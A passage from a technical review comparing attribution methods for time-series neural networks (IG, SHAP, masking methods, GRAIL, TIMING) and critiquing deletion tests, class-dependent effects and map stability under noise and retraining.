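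Methods that replace readings can also treat a stretch of one channel as a unit. Serramazza and colleagues divided each channel into 5 to 20 chunks and averaged the results. This cut the running time sharply and raised feature ablation's score in five of the six cases, to about the level of IG in three of them. KernelSHAP, which has far fewer effects to estimate with chunks, rose clearly above random on several networks. Chunks that spanned all channels at once gave poor results, so it was necessary to treat the channels separately.

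Serramazza and colleagues recommend replacement-based methods over gradient-based ones. Their results support this for SHAP, but not for feature ablation on the real recordings, where IG did about as well or better, even against the chunked version. SHAP is also much slower than IG, taking 6.3 hours rather than 15.5 seconds on the synthetic data with the transformer.

They consider the ECG task too easy to be a good test of attribution methods, because a simple classifier that ignores the order of the readings reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.1% to 96.7% for the time series models. This also weakens the ECG results of Turbé and colleagues.

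Even after the bad rules are gone, the remaining ones can disagree. For the transformer on the weightlifting data, with 15 chunks per channel, each of three kinds of noise produced a different winner. (Feature permutation replaces readings with those from other windows.)

| Noise used as the replacement | SHAP | Feature ablation | Feature permutation | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.871 | 0.776 | 0.653 | 0.522 |
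| Matched to each channel and time step | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.654 | 0.289 |
| Matched to the dataset as a whole | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.633 | 0.565 |

The researchers also used attribution maps to choose channels. The full weightlifting data have 50 channels, and an expert had picked eight, which were the heights of both shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips. SHAP and feature ablation agreed on a different eight, only three of which the expert had picked. New networks trained on either selection did about equally well. The transformer reached 82.8% with the channels from the maps and 84.4% with the expert's. So a channel ranking can be useful for discarding sensors even if another selection works about as well, which is expected when the movements of different body parts are closely linked.

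IG also performed consistently on multichannel data other than sensor signals. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran deletion tests on hospital records, which contain diagnosis codes and laboratory results. IG beat a random ranking in all nine combinations of task and network, whereas DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than the random ranking in three.

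### Neutral and realistic replacements

All the rules so far fill the gap with something simple. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also aims for a realistic replacement. Its software divides a signal into regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and describes each by features like its level, slope and peak. To remove a region, it draws typical values for these features and generates a new stretch that joins smoothly with the signal on either side.

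GRAIL is an attribution method built on this idea. It estimates Shapley-type values for the regions, filling in the missing ones with generated stretches of signal. The study compares it with twelve existing methods, including IG but not Grad-CAM, and scores all of them twice, once with removed regions replaced by a neutral signal and once by a realistic one. The score is the rank correlation between the importance a method assigns to each region and how much the network's output changes when that region is removed. A score of 1 means the method ranks the regions in exactly the right order, and a negative score means the ranking is more wrong than right. All the tests use an Inception-type convolutional network.

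| Data | Windows | IG, neutral | IG, realistic | IG's place among the 12 existing methods (neutral / realistic) | GRAIL, neutral | GRAIL, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patterns | 30 | 0.568 | −0.288 | 1 / 5 | −0.184 | 0.872 |
| The same with added patient-like variables | 30 | 0.358 | 0.526 | 3 / 7 | 0.219 | 0.921 |
| Heartbeats, two older databases | 100 | 0.426 | 0.518 | 6 / 9 | 0.374 | 0.828 |
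| Heartbeats, LUDB database | 20 | 0.406 | 0.317 | 7 / 7 | 0.535 | 0.657 |
| Ford A | 24 | 0.311 | 0.077 | 8 / 4 | 0.048 | 0.864 |
| Wafer | 24 | 0.081 | 0.007 | 5 / 11 | −0.079 | 0.542 |

On the first synthetic dataset, IG was the best of all methods with the neutral replacement, but its ranking was worse than useless with the realistic one. GRAIL did better with the realistic replacement than with the neutral one. A method that measures importance by one kind of removal does well when the test removes readings in the same way, which Menadjiev and colleagues call "teaching to the test." The same objection applies to feature ablation in the earlier comparisons and to GRAIL's lead with the realistic replacement, because GRAIL computes its scores with the generator that the test uses.

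The reversal is also less alarming because it occurred on the synthetic set, where the replacement values were least realistic. The researchers checked how well the generator fitted the data, and the fit was worst on this set because a smooth generator models random background noise poorly. The fit was best on the heartbeats from the older databases, where IG scored 0.426 and 0.518, so its order was roughly right under both tests. On Ford A, all twelve existing methods scored between −0.05 and 0.09 with the realistic replacement, so IG's fourth place among them means very little.

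Menadjiev and colleagues argue that GRAIL's advantage on heartbeats is real because it persists with the neutral replacement. They base this on a comparison with two methods that, like GRAIL, score groups of readings. But in the same test, IG scored 0.426 and KernelSHAP 0.478, both better than GRAIL's 0.374. KernelSHAP came first on the LUDB heartbeats with 0.611, although it ranked near the bottom in Šimić and colleagues' study. In Menadjiev and colleagues' test, it had to rank a limited number of regions instead of every reading.

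These results again come from single-channel signals. LUDB contains several leads, but the scores in the table use only one, which the researchers found to be the least informative of three for this task. With all three leads, GRAIL's realistic score rose from 0.659 to 0.735, but the researchers did not compare it with IG on three leads.

What counts as realistic also depends on the generator. In a separate run on the first synthetic dataset, GRAIL had a realistic score of 0.662 and a neutral score of −0.092 with the standard generator. With a small neural network as the generator, the scores were 0.610 and 0.335. With a diffusion model, which builds a signal by gradually removing noise, they were 0.430 and 0.439, though this version ran with less compute.

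Neutral replacements would still be useful even with a perfect generator, because realistic and neutral replacements measure different things. Suppose a network's output depends on whether a heartbeat has a normal T wave, the small wave after the main spike. Replacing a normal T wave with another normal one changes nothing, so the realistic test scores the wave as unimportant. Replacing it with a flat line may change the output completely. The realistic test is therefore the right one for a doctor who wants to know what is unusual about this patient, and the neutral test is right for an engineer who wants to know which parts of the signal the network depends on.

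## How opposite signs and class differences distort deletion tests

Suppose four readings contribute +0.3, −0.3, +0.05 and +0.05 to a network's output, and deleting a reading removes exactly its contribution. A correct map gives the first two the highest absolute scores. Deleting those two together changes the output by 0 because their effects cancel, while deleting the other two changes it by 0.1. A map that ranks the readings in reverse would therefore do better on a test that deletes the top readings all at once.

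If we instead delete one reading at a time and add up the sizes of the changes, the two strongest readings give 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the two weakest give 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which ranks the pairs correctly.

Jang and colleagues argue that cancellation has made IG look worse than it is and steered research towards methods whose scores all point in one direction. Their main evidence comes from MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records with 32 measurements over 48 hours for each of 22,988 intensive care stays. A recurrent network predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. When the researchers deleted the 10% of readings with the highest absolute IG scores, the network kept its prediction for 97.4% of patients. When they used the same IG scores but deleted the readings with the highest positive values, the network kept its prediction for only 85.5%. With Extrmask, the best of three newer methods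 on this test, the figure was 93.0%.

Ranking by signed score is one way to avoid cancellation, and Turbé and colleagues did something similar by replacing only readings with positive scores. But such a test leaves out evidence against the class, and it favors signed methods over methods that report only magnitudes.

### Adding up the changes

Jang and colleagues therefore rank readings by absolute score and delete them one at a time. Their two measures are cumulative prediction difference (CPD) and cumulative prediction preservation (CPP):

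$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\rVert_1 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CPP}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow}) \big\rVert_1$$

F(x) is the list of class probabilities. The window $x_k^{\uparrow}$ lacks the k readings with the highest absolute scores, and $x_k^{\downarrow}$ lacks the k with the lowest. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. A good map has a high CPD and a low CPP.

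With two classes, any probability one class gains is lost by the other, so CPD includes every change twice. IG's CPD on MIMIC-III after 50 deletions was 0.342, so the predicted probability of death moved by a total of 0.171, counting both rises and falls.

### Methods that learn a mask

The newer methods in the comparison learn which readings to keep. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) distinguishes two ways to set up this search. The deletion game hides as little of the input as possible while changing the output as much as possible, and the preservation game keeps as little of the input as possible while leaving the output nearly unchanged.

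Enguehard's own method, Extrmask, plays the preservation game. It gives every cell a mask value m between 0 and 1, which becomes the cell's score, and trains a small recurrent network r to supply replacements:

$$\tilde x = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r(x) \qquad\qquad \min_{m,\,r}\; \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lVert r(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes cell-by-cell multiplication. The first term keeps the mask small, the middle term keeps the replacements near zero, and the last penalises any change in the output of the network f. Without the middle term, r could copy the window and make every reading look unnecessary.

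Learned replacements help with repeating patterns. If a signal spikes at regular intervals, replacing one spike with an average breaks the rhythm, which alone may change the output. A learned replacement can put another spike in its place.

Two later methods are designed to make the altered windows more realistic. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ContraLSP, which pulls the replacements towards those for dissimilar recordings and pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced TimeX++ in a paper of the same name. It trains one network to produce masks and another to turn the masked window into a complete series that resembles the training data. The original classifier must give this series the same label. A classifier retrained on masked windows could learn to recognise the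 label from how the mask alters the values rather than from the sensor signal.

The preservation game misses evidence against the class. In the example with four readings, the output is 0.1. If the mask can only keep or drop each reading, the smallest set that preserves this output exactly is the two weakest readings. If the mask can keep fractions, a third of the first reading is enough. In both cases, the reading that contributes −0.3 gets a score of zero. Jang and colleagues observed the same tendency in the masking methods on real data.

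The table shows their results on MIMIC-III when deleted readings are replaced with zeros. The middle columns give results for deleting the top 20% of readings at once, and the last column for deleting 50 readings one at a time.

| Method | Predictions kept (lower is better) | Average fall in class probability (higher is better) | CPD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.127 | 0.013 |
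| Extrmask | 93.2% | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| TimeX++ | 98.7% | −0.009 | 0.027 |
| IG | 97.4% | 0.001 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.004 | 0.366 |

ContraLSP comes first on the predictions kept and last on CPD. Cancellation explains IG's poor result in the middle columns well, since ranking by signed score largely removed the problem, but it doesn't fully explain ContraLSP's very low CPD. A mask that gives hundreds of readings a value close to 1 hardly ranks them, so the first 50 deletions may miss the most influential ones. A graded map therefore has an advantage here that is unrelated to signs.

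In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend TimeX++ with a search for a realistic change that would give the window another label, penalising changes outside the mask. They describe this as causal verification of the mask. A successful search shows that changing the marked readings can alter the label, but changing other readings might alter it too.

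### TIMING keeps part of the signal intact

TIMING is the version of IG that holds random segments of the window at their real values while the rest shrinks towards a baseline of zero:

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = x_{t,d}\;\mathbb{E}_M\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(\alpha\,(M \odot x) + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

M is a table that marks each reading with a 1 or a 0. Readings marked 1 shrink with α, and those marked 0 keep their real values. The formula averages over many random choices of M, but counts a reading only when it is marked 1. In practice, the software draws a new M at every point on the path, so TIMING needs no more gradient calculations than IG.

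On MIMIC-III, Jang and colleagues used 50 segments, each covering 10 to 48 time steps of one channel. Allowing for overlaps, roughly 60% of the cells keep their real values at any point, so the altered windows stay closer to real recordings.

TIMING still satisfies implementation invariance, because it depends only on gradients. It also satisfies sensitivity, because if only one reading differs from the baseline, holding the others fixed changes nothing, and TIMING gives that reading the same score as IG.

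Completeness is lost, so users can no longer check the arithmetic by adding up the scores, or read a score as a share of the output. The model from earlier multiplies an accelerometer reading of 2 by a gyroscope reading of 3. If each reading has an even chance of being held at its full value, the accelerometer scores 3 when both readings shrink, as in ordinary IG. When the gyroscope stays at 3, the accelerometer's gradient is 3 all along the path, so its score is 6. The average is 4.5. The gyroscope also gets 4.5, so the two scores add up to 9, although the output is 6.

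The next table gives the CPD on six datasets after deleting the top 10% of readings. PAM covers eight activities, recorded in 17 channels by three wearable motion sensors. Boiler has 20 channels from simulated heating boilers, and the last three datasets have one channel each.

| Dataset | IG, mean | TIMING, mean | Extrmask, zero | IG, zero | TIMING, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.243 | 0.250 | 0.305 | 0.549 | 0.597 |
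| PAM | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.380 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Boiler | 0.759 | 1.259 | 0.400 | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Epilepsy (EEG) | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Wafer | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.202 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.176 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

IG beat Extrmask on every dataset, so the evidence for IG over the masking methods doesn't depend on hospital records. TIMING's improvement over IG is large on Boiler and Wafer but small elsewhere. On PAM, when zeros replace the removed values, the gap of 0.029 is about the size of the standard errors, which are 0.022 for IG and 0.033 for TIMING.

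Segments seem to matter little on MIMIC-III. After 50 deletions, holding single random cells instead of segments gave a CPD of 0.350 to 0.354, between IG's 0.342 and TIMING's 0.366. The standard errors are all about 0.02.

TIMING also has a built-in advantage on CPD. CPD deletes a few readings from an otherwise intact window, and TIMING measures gradients in largely intact windows. Both also use zero as the baseline. When deleted readings were replaced with the mean instead, TIMING only tied with Gradient SHAP on MIMIC-III, at 0.250. Menadjiev and colleagues criticized other comparisons for "teaching to the test", and the same objection applies here.

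### Does a swinging output mean a better map?

CPD measures the total distance the output moves rather than its net change, so two rankings of the same readings can get very different values. Suppose a probability is the logistic function of the sum of four contributions, +3, +3, −3 and −3, so it starts at 0.5. All four have the same absolute size, so a ranking may put them in any order.

Deleting the two positive readings first lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.047 and then to 0.002. The second deletion has little effect because the probability is already close to zero. Deleting the negative readings then brings it back to 0.5, and the absolute changes add up to 0.995. If the deletions alternate between positive and negative readings, the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.047 and back twice, and the absolute changes add up to 1.81, even though the alternating ranking is no more accurate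 than the first.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs inflate the measure, and say that methods should not use signs to set the order. That forbids deliberate manipulation, but a ranking can also alternate by chance.

The deletion itself can also move the output. A single zero in the middle of a smooth signal creates a sharp notch, and a network may react to the notch wherever it occurs. CPP partly checks for this because it removes the lowest-scored readings first, and notches there would also move the output. A random ranking would be a more direct control, but Jang and colleagues don't include one.

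A high CPD is reasonable evidence that a map has identified readings that influence the output in one direction or the other, but it doesn't show that these readings together account for the label. That also depends on the net change, and reporting both would take no extra work. In the four-reading example, the user would see a CPD-style total of 0.6 beside a net change of 0 and could tell that strong evidence on both sides had cancelled.

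The masking methods still do better at recovering planted signals. In the synthetic Switch-Feature dataset, a hidden state changes over time and determines which of three channels sets the label. Jang and colleagues report the following results, with precision and recall averaged over many thresholds.

| Method | CPD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
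| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |

The ContraLSP paper includes a test in which the output is a sum of squared readings. With a baseline of zero, IG returns exactly those squares, which account perfectly for the output. Its precision was 1.00, but its recall was 0.13, compared with 0.97 for ContraLSP. Much of this gap may come from how recall is measured. Most squares are small beside the largest one, so they fall below most thresholds, whereas the 1s in a binary mask exceed nearly all of them.

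The known answer in Switch-Feature is also incomplete. It marks only the channel that sets the label at each moment, but a network has to infer the hidden state to identify that channel. All three channels carry information about the state because their average levels change with it, so a faithful map could mark all three and score lower on precision.

Extrmask's results also vary between studies. On State, a similar synthetic dataset, Enguehard reported a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.781, while Jang and colleagues reported 0.557 and 0.012. The gap is probably due to different settings. A user with real recordings would have no known answer to check against, and so couldn't tell that the settings were wrong.

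### One class responds and the other doesn't

Deletion tests can also fail for one class while working for another. If a phone classifier labels any flat signal "standing", replacing readings with the channel's mean shifts the prediction for a walking window towards "standing" but barely changes the prediction for a standing window, however good the map is. The map would then look faithful for walking and useless for standing.

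Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found this pattern on real recordings. They tested five attribution methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and four single-channel datasets. Their deletion score is the average gap between the "least relevant first" and "most relevant first" curves. On Ford B, with InceptionTime and occlusion maps, the scores for one class stayed close to zero under all six main replacement rules, while the other class responded much more.

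They suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with a particular class, as in the phone example. This could also explain why, in an earlier benchmark they cite, at most 60% of the windows changed label on most datasets, whichever of 16 replacement rules the testers used.

To expose the problem, they subtract a penalty Δ from the average deletion score:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha\,\Delta \qquad\qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_i - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_j\big|$$

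C is the number of classes, $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_i$ is the average score for class i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With two classes of equal size and α = 1, the adjusted score is the score of the worse class. For example, if one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average and Δ are both 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

The table shows the effect with zero replacement and InceptionTime.

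| Dataset | IG, average | IG, adjusted | Occlusion, average | Occlusion, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford A | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| Ford B | 0.091 | 0.013 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices (7 classes) | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On Ford A, IG's whole score comes from one class, which must have scored about 0.35 while the other scored zero. ElectricDevices looks better, but Baer and colleagues warn that averaging over its 21 pairs of classes can hide large differences between a few of them.

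Unequal class sizes make the average even less informative. On Wafer, IG's score is about 0.15 for one class and 0.01 for the other. Baer and colleagues sampled the same number of windows from each class, but 89% of the windows in the full test set belong to one class. The average over that set would be about 0.13 if the larger class had the higher score, and about 0.02 if the smaller class did.

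Changing the replacement value didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried nine constants from −2 to 2, and none raised IG's adjusted score above 0.022 on either Ford dataset. For InceptionTime on Ford A, a constant of −1 lowered the score to −0.091, so the same map appeared to rank the readings backwards for at least one class.

### The same effect on synthetic series

In a follow-up study, Baer and colleagues looked for the cause using the synthetic series described earlier, where two classes differ only in the height or length of a feature. Averaged over methods and networks, the maps matched the known answer better for the class with the taller or longer feature in seven of eight datasets. The deletion scores, however, were better for the class with the lower or shorter feature in six of eight. For individual windows, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18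 to 0.29.

The results differ widely between networks, which the averages don't show. The table shows the results for IG with zero replacement on two of the datasets where the classes differ in height.

| Feature | Network | Deletion score, low / high | Match with known answer, low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | ResNet | 0.778 / −0.067 | 0.170 / 0.262 |
| Sine wave | InceptionTime | 0.537 / 0.415 | 0.256 / 0.645 |
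| Trend | ResNet | 0.446 / 0.051 | 0.074 / 0.278 |
| Trend | InceptionTime | −0.011 / 0.718 | 0.451 / 0.588 |

Both networks learned from the same trend series, but they differ in which class responds to deletion. The data alone therefore can't explain the difference, which fits the idea that each network learns its own association between replacement values and classes.

The first row is suspicious for another reason. A deletion score of 0.778 means that the probability of "low wave" averaged at most 0.222 after the top readings were removed. The ResNet must have classified most of these windows as containing the high wave, even though replacing readings with zeros makes a wave weaker. It was probably reacting to gaps in the signal, which were absent from its training data. By the usual standard, this would still count as the most faithful result in the table.

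Baer and colleagues conclude that map quality does differ between classes, because the effect also appears when they compare maps with the known answer. But they acknowledge that a network may use only part of the planted feature, which would make a faithful map look poor. For the datasets that differ in length, the deletion test also removed 30 readings from one class and 60 from the other, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

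### Reporting results by class

The simplest correction Baer and colleagues recommend is to report deletion scores separately for each class. The penalty is useful for comparing many methods at once, but it assumes that a good map should do equally well on every class. That may be wrong when one class is defined by the absence of something. If a network labels a window "standing" because it contains no footfalls, there may be no decisive reading in the window, and a low deletion score would be correct.

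Their third recommendation is to test each window with several replacements that push the output towards different classes. In the phone example, a tester could replace parts of a standing window with real stretches of walking. The tester can find out which windows need this by running the network once on a fully replaced window. A deletion test using that replacement rule can measure little for windows of the class the network predicts.

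All the class comparisons by Baer and colleagues use single-channel series, so they don't measure how often the problem affects channel rankings. CPD doesn't remove this problem. If replacing readings only confirms the label a window already has, the output barely changes, so adding up the changes one at a time still gives a total near zero.

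## Stability under sensor noise and retraining

Deletion tests evaluate one map of one trained network. They don't show whether the map would stay much the same under changes that ought to make little difference, such as slightly different sensor noise, a recording from another day or wearer, or retraining with another random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. A map can be stable under one of these changes and not the others, so each needs its own test.

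### Measuring how much a map changes

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the cells in two maps. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell i, and there are n cells and no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means a reversed order. If four cells rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one map and 2, 1, 3, 4 in the other, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Swapping the bottom two cells instead would also give 0.8, although users mostly look at the top of the ranking. Over hundreds of cells, ρ can stay high even when the few cells a user reads change rank.

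Maximum sensitivity instead looks for the small disturbance that changes the map M most:

$$\max_{\lVert \hat X - X\rVert \le a} \lVert M(\hat X) - M(X)\rVert$$

In practice, software tries random disturbances no larger than *a* and keeps the biggest change in the scores. This measure depends on the size of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would make a method look ten times as stable.

### Noise and seeds on engine sensors

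*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested both noise and retraining on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated recordings of turbofan engines running until they fail. The networks receive 30 flight cycles of sensor data and predict how many cycles remain, capped at 125. On the main subset, the root-mean-square error was 15.5 cycles for an LSTM and 16.1 for a small transformer.

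The maps for the LSTM came from IG and occlusion. IG used a zero baseline and 24 points on the path, and occlusion set three consecutive readings of one sensor to zero at a time. The maps for the transformer came from the attention weights of the last layer, which give one score per time step, and that score was copied to every sensor.

The noise test added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the standardised readings and compared the absolute scores before and after. The retraining test used a second LSTM trained with another seed. The study also included deletion and insertion tests. Insertion starts from a window of zeros and restores the highest-scored cells, so a small remaining gap to the original prediction is good. All the results below come from the same 40 engines.

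| | IG (LSTM) | Occlusion (LSTM) | Attention (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation after noise | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Rank correlation between two seeds | 0.634 | 0.559 | – |
| Change in prediction after deleting the top 20% | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles | 12.6 cycles |
| Gap left after restoring only the top 20% | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 39.1 cycles |

Attention was as stable under noise as IG and occlusion, but deleting its top-ranked cells changed the prediction only about a third as much. Some of that gap may come from the experimental set-up. The maps explain different networks, and the attention map gives all sensors the same score at each time step, so its top 20% is six whole time steps, whereas IG and occlusion can select single readings. The comparison also lacked a random ranking as a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attention only as a profile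 over time, never to identify a sensor.

The noise was too weak to reveal a difference between the methods. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, IG multiplies each reading by a fixed weight. Noise of 0.05 leaves a correlation of 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999, between the old and new readings, so the map can hardly change. Nguyen and colleagues tested only this level, which they acknowledge is a convention rather than a figure from a sensor's data sheet.

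The figure of 0.63 probably overstates the agreement between seeds. With a baseline of zero, every IG score has the reading itself as a factor, and that factor is the same for both networks. If readings and gradients were independent and normally distributed, two networks with unrelated gradients would still produce absolute scores with a rank correlation just under 0.5. Engine data won't fit that assumption exactly, but this value is a fairer comparison than zero. Occlusion has a similar problem, since setting a small reading to zero changes the output of any network very little.

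We also can't tell from one pair of seeds whether 0.63 is typical. Nguyen and colleagues repeated only the deletion test on two harder subsets with six operating conditions, using 20 engines from each. Occlusion moved the prediction further than IG on both subsets, by 61 cycles against 42 and by 52 against 35. The test favours occlusion, as in the earlier comparisons.

### Two channels with the same signal

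Different seeds can produce different maps even when the attribution method makes no mistake. Suppose two channels both carry the signal s, and a model outputs the weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Three choices of weights give the same predictions:

| Weights | Output | IG scores | Output if channel 1 fails and reads zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | s | (s, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | s | (0, s) | s |
| (½, ½) | s | (s/2, s/2) | s/2 |

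All three maps are faithful. The last column shows why the difference matters to an engineer, and no accuracy test on intact recordings would reveal that difference.

The model's final weights depend on the random seed. Because the channels are identical, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. For example, weights that start at (0.3, −0.1) end at (0.7, 0.3), and weights that start at (−0.2, 0.4) end at (0.2, 0.8). Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the difference and makes the two weights more equal.

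*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two deep networks can predict the same label for every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. *Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents* (2026) also warns that attribution can shift between correlated inputs.

Many engine sensors respond to the same wear, so duplication is a plausible cause of the disagreement on C-MAPSS, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test it. A test could add up the signed scores of strongly correlated sensors before comparing seeds. In the example above, this total is s for every choice of weights. If grouping sensors this way increased agreement between real networks, the networks would differ mainly in which of several equivalent sensors they use.

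Retraining also changes attribution maps for image classifiers. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained image classifiers with new seeds, dropout rates or orders of the training data, then trained a simple classifier to identify which of two networks an IG or SHAP map explained. With SHAP maps of handwritten digits, this classifier was right about 97% of the time, although the networks were both about 99% accurate. On a scale where 100% means indistinguishable maps, the average for neural networks was about 33%. The test is strict, because a tiny but systematic difference is enough to identify a network.

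The randomness in an attribution method seems to matter less than the randomness in the network it explains. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which used bidirectional LSTMs to analyse students' behaviour in online courses, changing the network's seed altered the importance scores far more than changing the explanation method's seed.

### Robustness across nine methods

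Löffler and colleagues measured maximum sensitivity and five other properties. They used two convolutional networks on six public datasets and, for the last row of this table, a set of recordings from a sensor on an electric screwdriver.

| Property | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Map changes little under small disturbances | LRP, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP | Plain gradient, LIME, SmoothGrad |
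| Maps are similar for windows of the same class | Guided Grad-CAM, IG | SmoothGrad, LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Deleting top readings lowers the class probability | Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM | IG |
| Map changes when weights become random | Plain gradient, IG, LIME, KernelSHAP | LRP, guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation |
| Maps differ between the likeliest and least likely class | Grad-CAM | IG, guided backpropagation |
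| High scores fall within the labelled stretch | Grad-CAM | LRP, IG |

Stability alone proves little about an attribution method. Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, was stable under disturbances and across windows, but its maps also stayed similar when the network's weights were random. KernelSHAP was robust too, but the scores in its maps of the screwdriver data looked randomly assigned.

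IG's weak deletion results conflict with most results from the earlier comparisons. Löffler and colleagues suspect that IG's zero baseline is the cause. Random maps also did surprisingly well on the deletion test, scoring 0.57 in one case. Small differences between methods on this test therefore mean little.

The formula for maximum sensitivity doesn't correct for the size of the scores, which can distort comparisons between methods. In *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations*, Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2022) tested a network that recognised emotional states from body sensors, including eight chest-worn channels from 15 people in the WESAD dataset. They disturbed half of each window with random noise, and also looked for similar windows with the same label in the training data. On WESAD, the largest change in the map averaged below 1 for IG and LIME but about 12.5 for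 SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's scores were much larger to begin with, which they give as the likely explanation. Dividing each change by the size of the map would have made the methods comparable.

### What averaging over noise gains and costs

SmoothGrad makes many copies of the window, adds different random noise z to each and averages their gradients:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\nabla S_c(x+z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

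If a network has a single input x and outputs ReLU(x), its gradient is 0 at x = −0.1 and 1 at x = 0.1, so slight sensor noise can switch a plain gradient map between 0 and 1. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian input noise with σ = 0.2 gives 0.31 and 0.69 at these two readings. The smoothed map changes less, but its values are gradients of a blurred version of the network, not of the network itself.

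In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) analyze how smoothing trades fidelity to the original gradients for stability under retraining. They prove an upper bound on how much a map depends on the particular training examples, and this bound falls as σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, grows. Their upper bound on the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where m is the number of inputs. On photographs, smoothing made the maps from networks trained on separate halves of the data more similar, but moved them away from the original gradients. They therefore consider smoothing more suitable for studying a phenomenon than for finding out why a network misclassified one example.

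This makes SmoothGrad's poor results on sensor data look odd. One likely reason is that Löffler and colleagues averaged only 60 copies and Fouladgar and colleagues only 20. The error of an average over 20 random copies is still 22% of the spread between single copies. Fouladgar and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's sensitivity was almost the same whether the noise in the window had a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.1. On WESAD, sensitivity rose with SmoothGrad's σ, although more smoothing should make a map steadier. Both findings suggest that they mostly measured SmoothGrad's own randomness. Using the same noise for both maps, or many more copies, would remove most of it.

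Smoothing does not solve the problem of duplicated channels. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so a model with weights (1, 0) on two identical channels still gets a map of (1, 0) after averaging. Averaging the maps of many retrained networks would give the two channels roughly equal shares, but that average describes the networks as a group and could be wrong for the one in use.

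### Another recording or another wearer

An interpretability method may work on average but fail for a particular patient. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* therefore measures how much faithfulness varies between windows. In its opening example, replacing the 15% of readings ranked most important lowers the class probability by an average of 66%. The probability falls sharply in two of the four windows shown and barely changes in the other two.

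The study describes the distribution of these falls by its skewness (lopsidedness) and its excess kurtosis (how peaked it is and how heavy its tails are):

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\kappa_3}{\kappa_2^{3/2}} \qquad\qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\kappa_4}{\kappa_2^2} - 3$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is the average of the i-th power of the deviations from the mean. Ideally, skewness is very negative and kurtosis is high, meaning that most windows respond strongly and only a few don't.

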